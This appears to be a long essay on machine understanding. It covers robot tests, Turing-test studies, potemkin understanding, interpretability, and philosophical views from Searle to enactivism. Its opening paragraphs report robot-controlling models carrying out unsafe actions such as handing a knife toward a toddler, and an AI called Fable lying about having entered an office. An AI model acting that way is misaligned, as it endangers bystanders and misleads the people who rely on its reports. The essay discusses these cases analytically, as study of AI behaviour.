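When a written story mentions a toddler and a knife, the writer has already recognised both and decided that they matter. With the robot, the model has to do this itself from a camera image. Haiku succeeded with the text, so its failures with the robot don't show that it lacked the knowledge that toddlers shouldn't be given knives. It might have mistaken the knife for something else, failed to detect the child, or recognised both and carried on because it was focused on the task.

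Experiments by other researchers can help tell these apart. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models refuse unsafe requests in text but comply when they control a robot. In one version of the robot test, the prompt also lists the objects, as the text version does. If a model refuses only when it has the list, it probably hadn't recognised the objects. If it complies even with the list, a failure to recognise them doesn't explain why. *SayDo* (2026), a similar comparison of six models on eleven simulated tasks, also records whether the model noticed the hazard.

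The office figure is about honesty rather than understanding. It counts the times Fable denied entering an office, not the times the robot went in, and it covers cases where Fable at least suspected the truth. A person who lies about having been in an office usually knows what an office is. Fable may have misread the building and walked into the wrong room, but its denial was dishonest about something it had at least partly understood.

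### What would it take to treat a cup as an object?

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought that a machine could have all these skills and still not take anything as an object. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that taking something as an object means holding your own states answerable to the thing itself. The machine would have to distinguish a cup from its idea of the cup, and revise the idea when it doesn't match the cup.

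In an earlier book, *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Smith imagined a "super-sunflower". An ordinary sunflower turns because the sun's light reaches it. The super-sunflower has a mechanism that keeps it turning while the sun is out of sight, so it faces the right way when the sun reappears. This is a simple kind of object permanence, since the flower keeps track of something it has lost contact with. But if the sun didn't come back, the flower would have no way to register this as an error.

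A network that passes a surprise test may not understand objects any better than the super-sunflower does. V-JEPA predicts that the ball will reappear, and its error rises when the ball doesn't. But the researchers calculate this error and call it surprise, and the network does nothing about it during the test. The prediction is also compared with vectors from another network, which learned along with the predictor, rather than with the ball itself. If that network leaves some feature of the ball out of its vectors, a change in that feature can't cause any error.

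Babies do more than look longer at events that surprise them. In 2015, the psychologists Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed some eleven-month-olds a toy car that seemed to roll through a solid wall, then let them play with it. These babies tended to bang the car against something, while babies who had seen the car float in mid-air tended to drop it. Both groups seemed to be checking what had surprised them, which is closer to what Smith had in mind than a long look is.

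Some of the walking-robot tasks also require checking. In one, a hidden fault gradually throws the robot off course, and the model has to notice this from the camera and compensate. In another, the robot turns less far than the model told it to, and the model has to notice and correct the error. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the second task. It could use its newest picture to correct its belief about which way it was facing, and Smith's account requires at least that ability.

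On the real robot, models sometimes held to a belief despite evidence against it. Older models reported getting closer to the table while they walked away from it. Opus 4.6 saw a small rubbish bin just ahead, decided that it was safely to one side, and walked into it, dragging it along by one leg. This looks like a failure to revise a belief in light of evidence, but it could also be poor perception again, because a model can't correct itself with a picture that it misreads.

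A better test would use objects that are easy to see but require the robot to check its beliefs about them. Suppose the robot watches someone put a red cup with a chipped rim behind a cereal box. An assistant then takes the cup away unseen, and the robot is asked to fetch it. A robot that only tracks likely positions might keep reaching behind the box and grasping nothing. Another might bring a red bowl. If the robot instead looked on the floor, asked who had moved the cup, and rejected a similar cup without the chip, it would be treating the cup as a particular object that must be somewhere, regardless of what the robot had believed about it.

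An engineer could program a search routine that did all this for cups and boxes, but Smith would not count that as answerability. The evidence would be stronger if the robot did as well with mirrors, photographs and other tricks it had not been prepared for. Existing tests that require a robot to discover and correct its own mistake come closest to testing for this.

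## What tests should a machine pass before we say it understands?

Any test of understanding can pass a machine that does only what the test requires. A robot that searches for a missing cup, for example, may grasp that the cup must be somewhere, or it may be running a routine that an engineer wrote to pass that test. A test can also fail something that does understand. Taddeo and Floridi's condition, that nobody may supply a machine with its meanings, would fail every human child, because children learn meanings from other people.

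### Can people tell it from a human?

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if interrogators can't reliably do so, they have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. The other minds reply rests on the same reasoning.

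In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 284 people, who had up to five minutes for both conversations. They later repeated it with 205 people and a 15-minute limit. They gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

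| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and got a very different result. Of 37 interrogators, 36 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. When a man pretended to be a woman instead, as in Turing's paper, interrogators were right only 16 times out of 37. The paper suggests that short time limits may explain why other models have passed. But GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and the prompt told it to use formal language. Longer conversations in this study also had no clear effect on accuracy, so the model and the prompt may matter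 more than the time limit.

The interrogators' questions reveal more than the scores. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on the human not knowing something that any AI would know. A few interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests humanlikeness, not intelligence.

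The Turing test is a poor test of understanding. A model fails as soon as it correctly identifies itself as a model, however much it understands. Blockhead, a hypothetical machine, would pass even though it only looks up its replies in a giant database.

### From conversation to a life among objects

Harnad calls the conversational test T2 and proposes a harder one, T3, for robots. To pass T3, a robot must both talk and interact with the things it talks about as a normal person does, over a lifetime rather than a single chat. The kitchen robot would have to discuss the red cup, find it, wash it, and remember years later who broke it. No existing robot comes close to passing T3. T4 would also require the machine's internal workings to match ours.

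Harnad accepts that language models pass T2, which is generous, because the test covers a lifetime of conversation, not fifteen minutes. His complaint that they pass by cheating is hard to reconcile with a test of performance. If a machine could talk like a person for a lifetime, the test itself would give no grounds for objecting to how it did so. A T3 robot might cheat too, by learning from recordings of millions of people's movements. Harnad could reply that no stock of recordings would prepare a robot for a lifetime of new objects, but many people once thought that no amount of text would prepare a machine for new conversations.

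T3 also excludes some people who clearly understand. Someone who is almost completely paralysed and communicates by blinking can't wash a cup. Harnad could treat passing T3 as strong evidence of understanding without making it a requirement, but then a language model's failure at T3 wouldn't show that the model understands nothing.

### Does it help to treat the machine as having beliefs?

Dennett proposed a test that doesn't require a machine to resemble a person. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if you can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. He called this approach the *intentional stance*. Suppose you are playing chess against a computer. You could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, or from what its designers built each part to do, but both methods are too slow. It is much easier to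 assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what a sensible player would do. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about whether a system that passes this test *really* has beliefs and desires.

If a thing counts as having beliefs whenever we can predict its behavior by assuming it has them, the test seems far too easy to pass. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it believes it is in the best spot in the room. Dennett replied that attributing beliefs to the lectern adds nothing to what we could predict without them. He was willing to say that a thermostat has very minimal beliefs, and he thought no sharp line separated thermostats from people.

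The intentional stance can also provide evidence that a machine doesn't understand. If you assume that the robot running π0.5 understands "pick up the milk" and wants to obey, you will be surprised when it reaches for the ketchup. You would predict its behaviour better by assuming that it repeats whatever movement it learned in that scene.

Blockhead is a harder case because treating it as an intelligent speaker predicts its conversation perfectly well, although it only looks up replies. Dennett set such examples aside because a table of all possible conversations would be too large to exist, so any real machine that talks that well must work in some other way. This is a good reason to trust the intentional stance in practice. It also suggests that successful predictions matter partly because they are evidence about the process inside.

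Critics say the intentional stance is only a useful way of talking. To answer them, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. If they didn't know he was buying shares, they would miss that a letter would have affected the market in the same way as his telephone call. That pattern exists whether or not anyone finds it useful to talk about it. The example is persuasive that the pattern is real, but it doesn't settle whether fitting the pattern is all there is to having a belief.

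### Can it use the concepts it defines?

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly usually assumes the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption works only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong.

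They describe each way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant example or statement as valid or invalid. The correct function is *f\**, and *F* is the set of functions that people might have. A minimal set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if

for every *f* in *F*: if *f* agrees with *f\** on all of *S*, then *f* = *f\**

Suppose a test has enough questions to rule out every way that people misunderstand a concept. A person who answers them all correctly must have the concept. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, so it could answer every question correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

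They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to apply the scheme, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. Overall, 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when they had to edit one. They misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper reports this as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that 1 means guessing.)

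Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people make the same mistakes. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make them. This is plausible for rhymes but less so for game theory, where many students can recite a definition but fail to construct an example. The models are also old, and their consistency varied widely. When judging examples it had written itself, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, did so less than 2% of the time.

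In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the design to newer models and a different kind of concept. They used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Someone who has grasped the rule should also be able to write it as a program, recognise grids that follow it, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid.

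Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of 400 standard puzzles, but managed all five of the other uses on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, the models managed all five on 1% to 8%.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to succeed at all five uses. A model that succeeded 90% of the time at each use, independently, would manage all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The new puzzles also lack a proper human baseline. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve the standard version, and they didn't report how people did on the other five uses.

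The contradictions are better evidence. Models often gave answers that broke a rule they had just written correctly as a program in a separate conversation. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were on both lists. It would be strange to say that it understood the rules of the remaining puzzles in one run but not the other. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) found something similar with ten tests of each rule. The share of rules that counted as solved fell steadily as the researchers required more correct answers. If a model either grasped a rule or didn't, it would get nearly all ten right or nearly all ten wrong, so the share would change little.

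Coherence is a good test of whether someone has a particular concept, but it can't show what the concept is about. Someone who had memorised the four-word dictionary could use KAV and LIR with perfect consistency without knowing what either meant. The test is also too strict if it demands perfect coherence, since people who can explain the sunk cost fallacy still sometimes sit through bad films because they have paid for the ticket.

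### What happens inside?

Some researchers look instead at how a system gets its answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three levels of understanding by what researchers find inside a network.

A network connects different descriptions of the same thing at the level of concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When they raised the pattern's activity to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

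At the next level, the network represents the current state of something, as Othello-GPT does with the game board. At the highest level, it finds a principle that unifies many facts. The clearest example is a small network that learned to add on a "clock" with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

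The researchers worked out how it did this. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it combines the two rotations and gives each possible answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

Here *k* sets how fast the circle turns. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 leaves a difference of 113, which is a whole number of turns, so its score is 1. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores high on all five.

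This is different from memorising a table, and Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. But a pocket calculator also follows a general method for adding, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. The network found its method by itself, but that is a fact about how it learned. Like the calculator, it can't count apples or explain why the method works. A system seems to understand a principle only when it can do more with it than produce one kind of answer.

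Beckmann and Queloz are more convincing when they say that a single model can use a general principle for one task and a crude shortcut for another. Researchers can ask which mechanism produced a particular answer instead of asking whether the model understands. That could help explain why GPT-5.4 solves a puzzle on one run and fails on the next.

A mechanism counts as evidence of understanding only because we already have some idea of what understanding enables people to do. We don't look inside other people's heads before saying they understand. If visitors from another planet talked and worked with us for years, we wouldn't stop saying they understand just because we learned that their brains add numbers in an unfamiliar way.

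### Would we hold it to what it says?

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that understanding is an inner process. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and gets everything right up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced that this continues the series in the same way. No finite number of correct answers could have ruled out such a mistake.

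Wittgenstein describes a pupil who watches someone write a series of numbers and suddenly says, "Now I can go on!" A formula may have come into the pupil's head, but that can happen to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Wittgenstein thought the circumstances entitle the pupil to say he understands, such as his having learned algebra and used similar formulas before. He also remarked that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think.

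The philosopher Robert Brandom points out that you can train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as a reason to believe that the thing is coloured. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment. Other people can ask for your reasons, hold you to what follows from your claim, and expect you to withdraw it if you can't defend it.

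Current language models can do much of this. They give reasons, draw inferences and retract mistakes. But they don't bear the consequences of what they say. After Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund rule, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh adds that the way we talk affects what a robot is to us. The same machine appears as a thing to an engineer who says "it has stopped" and as a kind of companion to an owner who says "you must be tired." He is mainly interested in how we should treat robots, and he doubts that we can establish what they are, apart from any relationship with them, before deciding how to speak to them.

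### Is it true, or just what we say?

Social practice settles some questions. A piece of paper is money because people treat it as money, and Air Canada is liable because a tribunal had the authority to say so. If understanding were like this, a robot would understand once enough people agreed that it did.

History gives a strong reason to doubt that something understands just because a community treats it as understanding. For centuries, laws in parts of Europe denied the right to make a will to people who were born deaf and couldn't speak, on the assumption that they couldn't understand what they were doing. Many of them could, so a community can be wrong about who understands, even though it can't be wrong in the same way about what it uses as money.

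Brandom's account handles this example better than one that relies on attribution alone. Deaf people could give and ask for reasons in sign language, whether or not a judge noticed. Likewise, whether a robot withdraws "the cup is behind the box" when it finds nothing there depends on the robot and not on how we treat it, although we decide whether anyone may sue it. Wittgenstein's point also holds in a weaker form. Our word "understand" developed around people, whose abilities tend to come together, and it may have no settled use for a machine that has only some of these abilities.

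### Several kinds of understanding

In a 2023 article, Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers behind the ARC study, and David Krakauer suggested that there may be more than one kind of understanding. People rely on concepts and ideas about causes, which they can apply to a new situation after very little experience, while language models rely on statistical patterns in far more text than anyone could read. Mitchell and Krakauer expected each kind to suit different problems, as different species suit different environments. They called for a science to study these kinds of understanding and their limits.

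This helps to explain why the tests give different results. A model that can discuss almost any subject but breaks its own rule about coloured grids doesn't fit easily on a single scale from "no understanding" to "human". But if every skill counts as its own kind of understanding, no machine can fail, and even a thermostat understands in its own way. The different kinds need something in common, and a reasonable minimum is that the system can use the same connections in new cases, including ones that its designers and testers didn't prepare it for.

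The table shows how four systems do on the tests. The results for the Chinese room assume, as Searle stipulated, that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. The robot runs π0.5.

| Test | Thermostat | Chinese room | Text-only language model | Instruction-following robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (T2) | Fails | Passes | Llama 3.1 passed for 15 minutes with a persona, but nobody has tested a lifetime | Fails, since it doesn't converse |
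| Conversation and action (T3) | Fails | Fails, since it has no body | Fails, since it has no body | Fails |
| Prediction from beliefs | Barely passes, since its design predicts its behaviour just as well | Passes | Usually passes in conversation | Often fails when the instruction changes; GPT-6 Astra does better |
| Coherent use of concepts | Doesn't apply | Passes | Mixed, and better in some models than in others | Fails on many new combinations of familiar words |
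| Mechanism | Has one state that tracks temperature and no connected concepts | Depends on the rulebook: a list of stored replies fails, but rules that track the story might pass | Passes for some tasks, such as Othello, and uses shortcuts for others | Has a state for the requested object's name, which seldom directs the arm |
| Answering for what it says | Fails | Can defend its answers in writing | Can defend and withdraw claims, but its owner is liable for them | Fails, since it makes no claims |

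## Does understanding require consciousness, or something to care about?

A robot that passed Harnad's T3 would talk and act like a person for a lifetime. Some philosophers think it might still understand nothing, but they disagree about what would be missing. For Searle, it would be the brain's power to produce mental states. For Harnad, it would be the feeling of understanding, and for John Haugeland, it would be caring about anything.

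### Is understanding more like milk or arithmetic?

Searle compared intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something, with milk. A computer can simulate the chemistry by which a cow makes milk, but the simulation produces no milk. In his view, the brain's physical and chemical properties produce beliefs and desires, much as a gland produces milk. A program that copies only the order of the steps in the brain's activity leaves those properties out.

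Some of Searle's critics proposed a program that would simulate the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she read a story and answered questions about it. Searle replied by imagining a man who operates a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in her brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, the water follows the pattern of her neurons, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese.

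It does sound absurd, but we may be bad judges of such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole reversed the example by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly doubt that squirting chemicals at their neighbours could produce someone who understands English.

Searle accepted that something other than a brain might understand. He thought Martians might have minds with a different chemistry, and that people might build an artificial nervous system that could think.

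Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, just as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. They reply that simulating some things is the same as doing them. A computer that simulates an abacus really adds, and the 51 it gets for 17 × 3 is a real answer. A person who loses to a chess program has lost a game of chess. A calculation, unlike milk, is a pattern of steps, so anything that goes through the steps has done the calculation. Functionalists think the same is true of understanding.

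Searle could accept the point about arithmetic. He wrote that his desk adding machine could calculate but had no intentionality, and that a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means four. So the reply doesn't refute him, but his examples assume that understanding depends on particular physical causes, as producing milk does, and he still has to show this.

He also accused his opponents of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, because they treated the physics of the brain as irrelevant. This is unfair to most functionalists, who can agree that every mind needs something physical to run on, just as every game of chess needs a board or a player's memory.

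### What does understanding feel like?

Searle later tied the mind more closely to consciousness. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he argued that every mental phenomenon is either conscious or could become conscious. Your belief that Paris is in France would count as mental even while you are asleep, because you can bring it to mind when you wake up.

In Harnad's view, meaning and understanding each have two sides. One is the ability to do things, such as answer questions about a cat on a mat or find the cat. The other is that it *feels like something* to understand "The cat is on the mat". He thinks chatbots have an astonishing amount of the ability and none of the feeling. A robot that passed T3 would have all of the ability but might still lack the feeling.

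The philosopher Galen Strawson gave an example of the feeling of understanding in 1994. Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences are very different because only Jacques understands them. You can notice something similar when you read "I saw her duck" first as being about a bird and then as being about someone lowering her head.

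Other philosophers, such as Terence Horgan and John Tienson, go further and argue that thoughts are about things because of conscious experience. They call this *phenomenal intentionality*. One argument for it is that theories based on a state's causes or history often leave its content unsettled, as with the frog whose state might mean "fly" or "food". But when you think about flies, you seem to know just by thinking that your thought is about flies rather than food.

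But Jacques's experience might be an effect of understanding the news rather than what his understanding consists of. There is also evidence that people can process meaning without being aware of it. In a 1998 experiment by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, people had to say whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before it appeared, a different number flashed for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, which kept people from noticing it. They answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. This happened even when one was a digit and the other a word, such as "9" and "six", so the effect didn't depend on the numbers looking alike.

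The hidden numbers had also appeared as visible ones, so people might simply have learned to connect each number with a button. But Lionel Naccache and Dehaene later found a similar effect with hidden numbers that people never had to respond to in the experiment. Their brains apparently registered how large a number was, even though they weren't conscious of reading it.

This is good evidence that a state can carry a meaning without being conscious at the time. It doesn't show that a being with no consciousness could have such states, because the participants were conscious people who had learned numbers in the ordinary way. Searle could say that their unconscious states count as meaningful only because of their connection with conscious ones. Registering that 9 is more than 5 is also much simpler than following a story.

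### Why did Haugeland think computers couldn't understand a joke?

Haugeland rejected the Chinese room argument but had his own reason for doubting that computers understand. In a 1979 essay he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) applies this argument to language models.

Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells one of Haugeland's examples, about a friend whose pet white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, to applause from passers-by. German has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating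 how embarrassing the incident was. He thought this required a sense of self that matters to the translator and that an awkward moment can damage.

This was wrong as a prediction about translation. Lemelin accepts that current models meet the kind of challenge Haugeland set. A model can choose *verlegen*, the German for "embarrassed", because it has learned from many stories about embarrassed people, whether or not anything has ever embarrassed it. Lemelin responds that caring is a condition for understanding anything, not an extra ability that improves a system's answers. If so, the success of translation programs doesn't refute Haugeland's view, but the rat story no longer supports it either.

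Haugeland gave a better argument in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. His argument concerned *original* intentionality, which a thing doesn't get from something else that already has it. Like many theorists of representation, he thought this required the possibility of being wrong about the world. Scientists make that possible by putting their theories at risk. A theory allows only some of the results that an experiment might produce, so a result can conflict with the theory. Someone who didn't care about such conflicts could not be a scientist. If a conflict persists despite every effort to resolve it, a responsible scientist has to be ready to give up the whole theory.

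This is close to Smith's view that treating a cup as an object means holding your idea of the cup answerable to the cup itself. It explains why caring might matter to meaning and not only to motivation. But a machine could be built to detect conflicts and abandon whatever caused them, so Haugeland would need to say what caring adds. He answered that people can decide whether to follow the rules they are given, while a computer can't refuse to run the program with the highest priority. When someone suggests that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule, he calls the idea "absurd, and even vile", but he doesn't give much of an argument against it.

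His standard is also very high. He thought that distinctively human original intentionality requires the deeper kind of responsibility, at least sometimes and in some people. A dog looking for its ball has no theory to give up, yet it seems to be looking for the ball whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

### Can anything matter to a machine that can't die?

Enactivists, who think minds grow out of how living things keep themselves alive, set a standard that even a single cell can meet. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss a robot with two inputs labelled "hunger" and "thirst". These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying the robot wants a drink is only a metaphor. The designer could relabel "thirst" as "boredom" without changing anything about the robot.

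They take their main idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared animals with a torpedo that steers towards its target. The torpedo still exists when someone switches it off, but an organism has to stay active to exist at all. A cell's chemical reactions, for example, build its membrane, which holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. Jonas thought that such a being has a concern of its own, which is to continue existing. Sugar is good for the cell and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks.

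Froese and Ziemke turn this into two requirements:

- *Constitutive autonomy*: the system consists of processes that produce and sustain one another, and that together separate it from its surroundings.
- *Adaptivity*: the system can register whether it is moving towards the limits of what it can survive, and can act to move away from them.

The second requirement comes from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. If a cell could survive only between 10 and 40 degrees, then 38 degrees would be a problem only if the temperature were rising. A cell that couldn't register whether it was rising or falling might survive by luck, but no change short of death would be better or worse *for it*. Froese and Ziemke say that both requirements are necessary for a meaningful perspective on the world, and they expect to find others.

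They apply this to an imaginary robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. Suppose its designers add a rule that it must stay on the left half. Crossing the middle would then be a failure only to the designers. Falling off seems different, because it could break the robot. But a robot that stays intact when it does nothing still doesn't depend on its own activity the way a cell does.

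The robots that come closest to having needs are ones that find their own energy. In the late 1940s, W. Grey Walter built mechanical "tortoises" that could return to a hutch to recharge their batteries. EcoBot-III, which researchers in Bristol presented in 2010, ran for a week by collecting food and water, using bacteria to turn the food into electricity, and getting rid of the waste. But if it starved, its body would remain intact, and someone could start it again with fresh bacteria. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University described robots made of magnetic bars that grew by attaching more bars to themselves, though they couldn't make the bars.

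Di Paolo studied adaptivity separately, in a simulation published in 2000. His robots evolved to approach lights, and their artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity left a certain range. When he swapped each robot's left and right sensors, it moved away from the light at first. After a long time, many approached the light again, although nothing in their evolution had prepared them for the swap. This shows that a system can recover a lost ability by keeping its internal activity stable. But Di Paolo had chosen the range, and the robots' existence did not depend on staying within it.

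### Does it matter whether a need evolved?

On the enactive view, it doesn't matter whether a need comes from natural selection, like a rat's hunger, or from an engineer. Froese and Ziemke's definition is based on how a system works now. If chemists made a living cell from scratch, it would have needs of its own from the start. So would Swampman, the person formed by lightning, despite having no history.

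For the same reason, evolving a robot on a computer doesn't give it needs. The designer still has to specify what kind of thing will evolve and which robots count as successful. Froese and Ziemke suggest that engineers should instead create conditions in which an agent can form and maintain itself. Copying the way the rat's whole body depends on food might be enough, but its hunger signal alone would not be.

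*Living systems* objects that the way organisms interact with their surroundings doesn't justify talk of purposes. A cell keeps going if it takes in sugar and stops if it doesn't, but it is a further step to say that the cell has a stake in the outcome. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, and nobody thinks the wax matters to it. Enactivists can answer that a flame doesn't regulate itself when it is about to go out. But regulation is another physical process, and it isn't obvious why adding it should make a system care about continuing to exist. Froese and Ziemke admit that their conclusion doesn't follow by strict logic, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the whole theory is.

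The need for mortality is also doubtful. If a doctor made a woman immortal overnight, so that she no longer needed food or rest, the word "cup" would presumably still mean something to her in the morning. Enactivists could say that she formed her concerns while she was mortal, but this would make her history matter after all. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses the less demanding idea that patterns of perceiving and acting might sustain themselves and give an artificial agent values. For example, someone in the habit of taking a short cut keeps the path clear, which makes it easier to take again. A robot with such habits would have something to lose even if its body could last forever.

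Even if enactivists are right about cells, a bacterium that swims towards sugar doesn't understand the word "sugar". Their theory is about how anything could matter to a system, and they would need to add much more to it to explain how a system could understand a treaty or a joke.

### Which of these claims could anyone test?

Each view has a part that researchers can investigate and a part that seems out of reach.

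| View | What the machine would lack | What experiments could show | What they couldn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | States that are about anything, and therefore understanding | Which brain processes people need in order to understand | Whether a machine that works differently also understands |
| Harnad | The felt side of understanding, though its words could be grounded | How much meaning people can process without awareness | Whether the machine feels anything |
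| Haugeland | Original intentionality, and therefore understanding | Whether the machine gives up beliefs that conflict with the evidence | Whether it cares about the conflict |
| Enactivists | A perspective from which things matter, though it might behave well | Whether machines that maintain themselves cope better with change | Whether anything is good or bad from the machine's point of view |

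Searle said that whether another chemistry could produce a mind is an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. A chemist can test for the sugar that photosynthesis produces, but Searle doesn't describe anything comparable that we could look for in a Martian or a machine, and he had already ruled out behaviour as proof.

Harnad accepts that his version can't be tested. He can't see why a robot would need feelings to pass T3, and if feelings make no difference to what the robot does, no test of its behavior will detect them. He adds that even if an all-knowing god told us that the robot did feel, we still wouldn't know how or why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who separate understanding from consciousness can accept that a program could understand language without feeling anything, or that a robot could be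 as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

The enactive view is the easiest to test, at least in part. Froese and Ziemke expect self-maintaining systems to be unusually robust because they maintain everything about themselves, including the mechanism that does the maintaining. Engineers could build two groups of robots that are as alike as possible, except that only one has to keep rebuilding itself, and compare how they cope with damage or unfamiliar surroundings. If the self-maintaining robots did no better, that would count against the prediction about robustness, but it would not show that they had no goals of their own.

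In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman defended machine understanding and called the argument about whether machines *really* understand a matter of definition. This is fair if two people agree about what a robot can do and what it feels, and disagree only about whether to call it understanding. It doesn't work for consciousness, because we can't settle whether a robot feels anything by choosing a definition.

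Sloman thought an ethical question would remain, and a more recent argument connects ethics with caring. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) writes that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to. He regards this care as a form of respect, and he thinks we owe respect to those who respect us. If he is right, anyone who thinks we owe a chatbot no respect must also deny that it has this kind of care for us, even if its answers are helpful.
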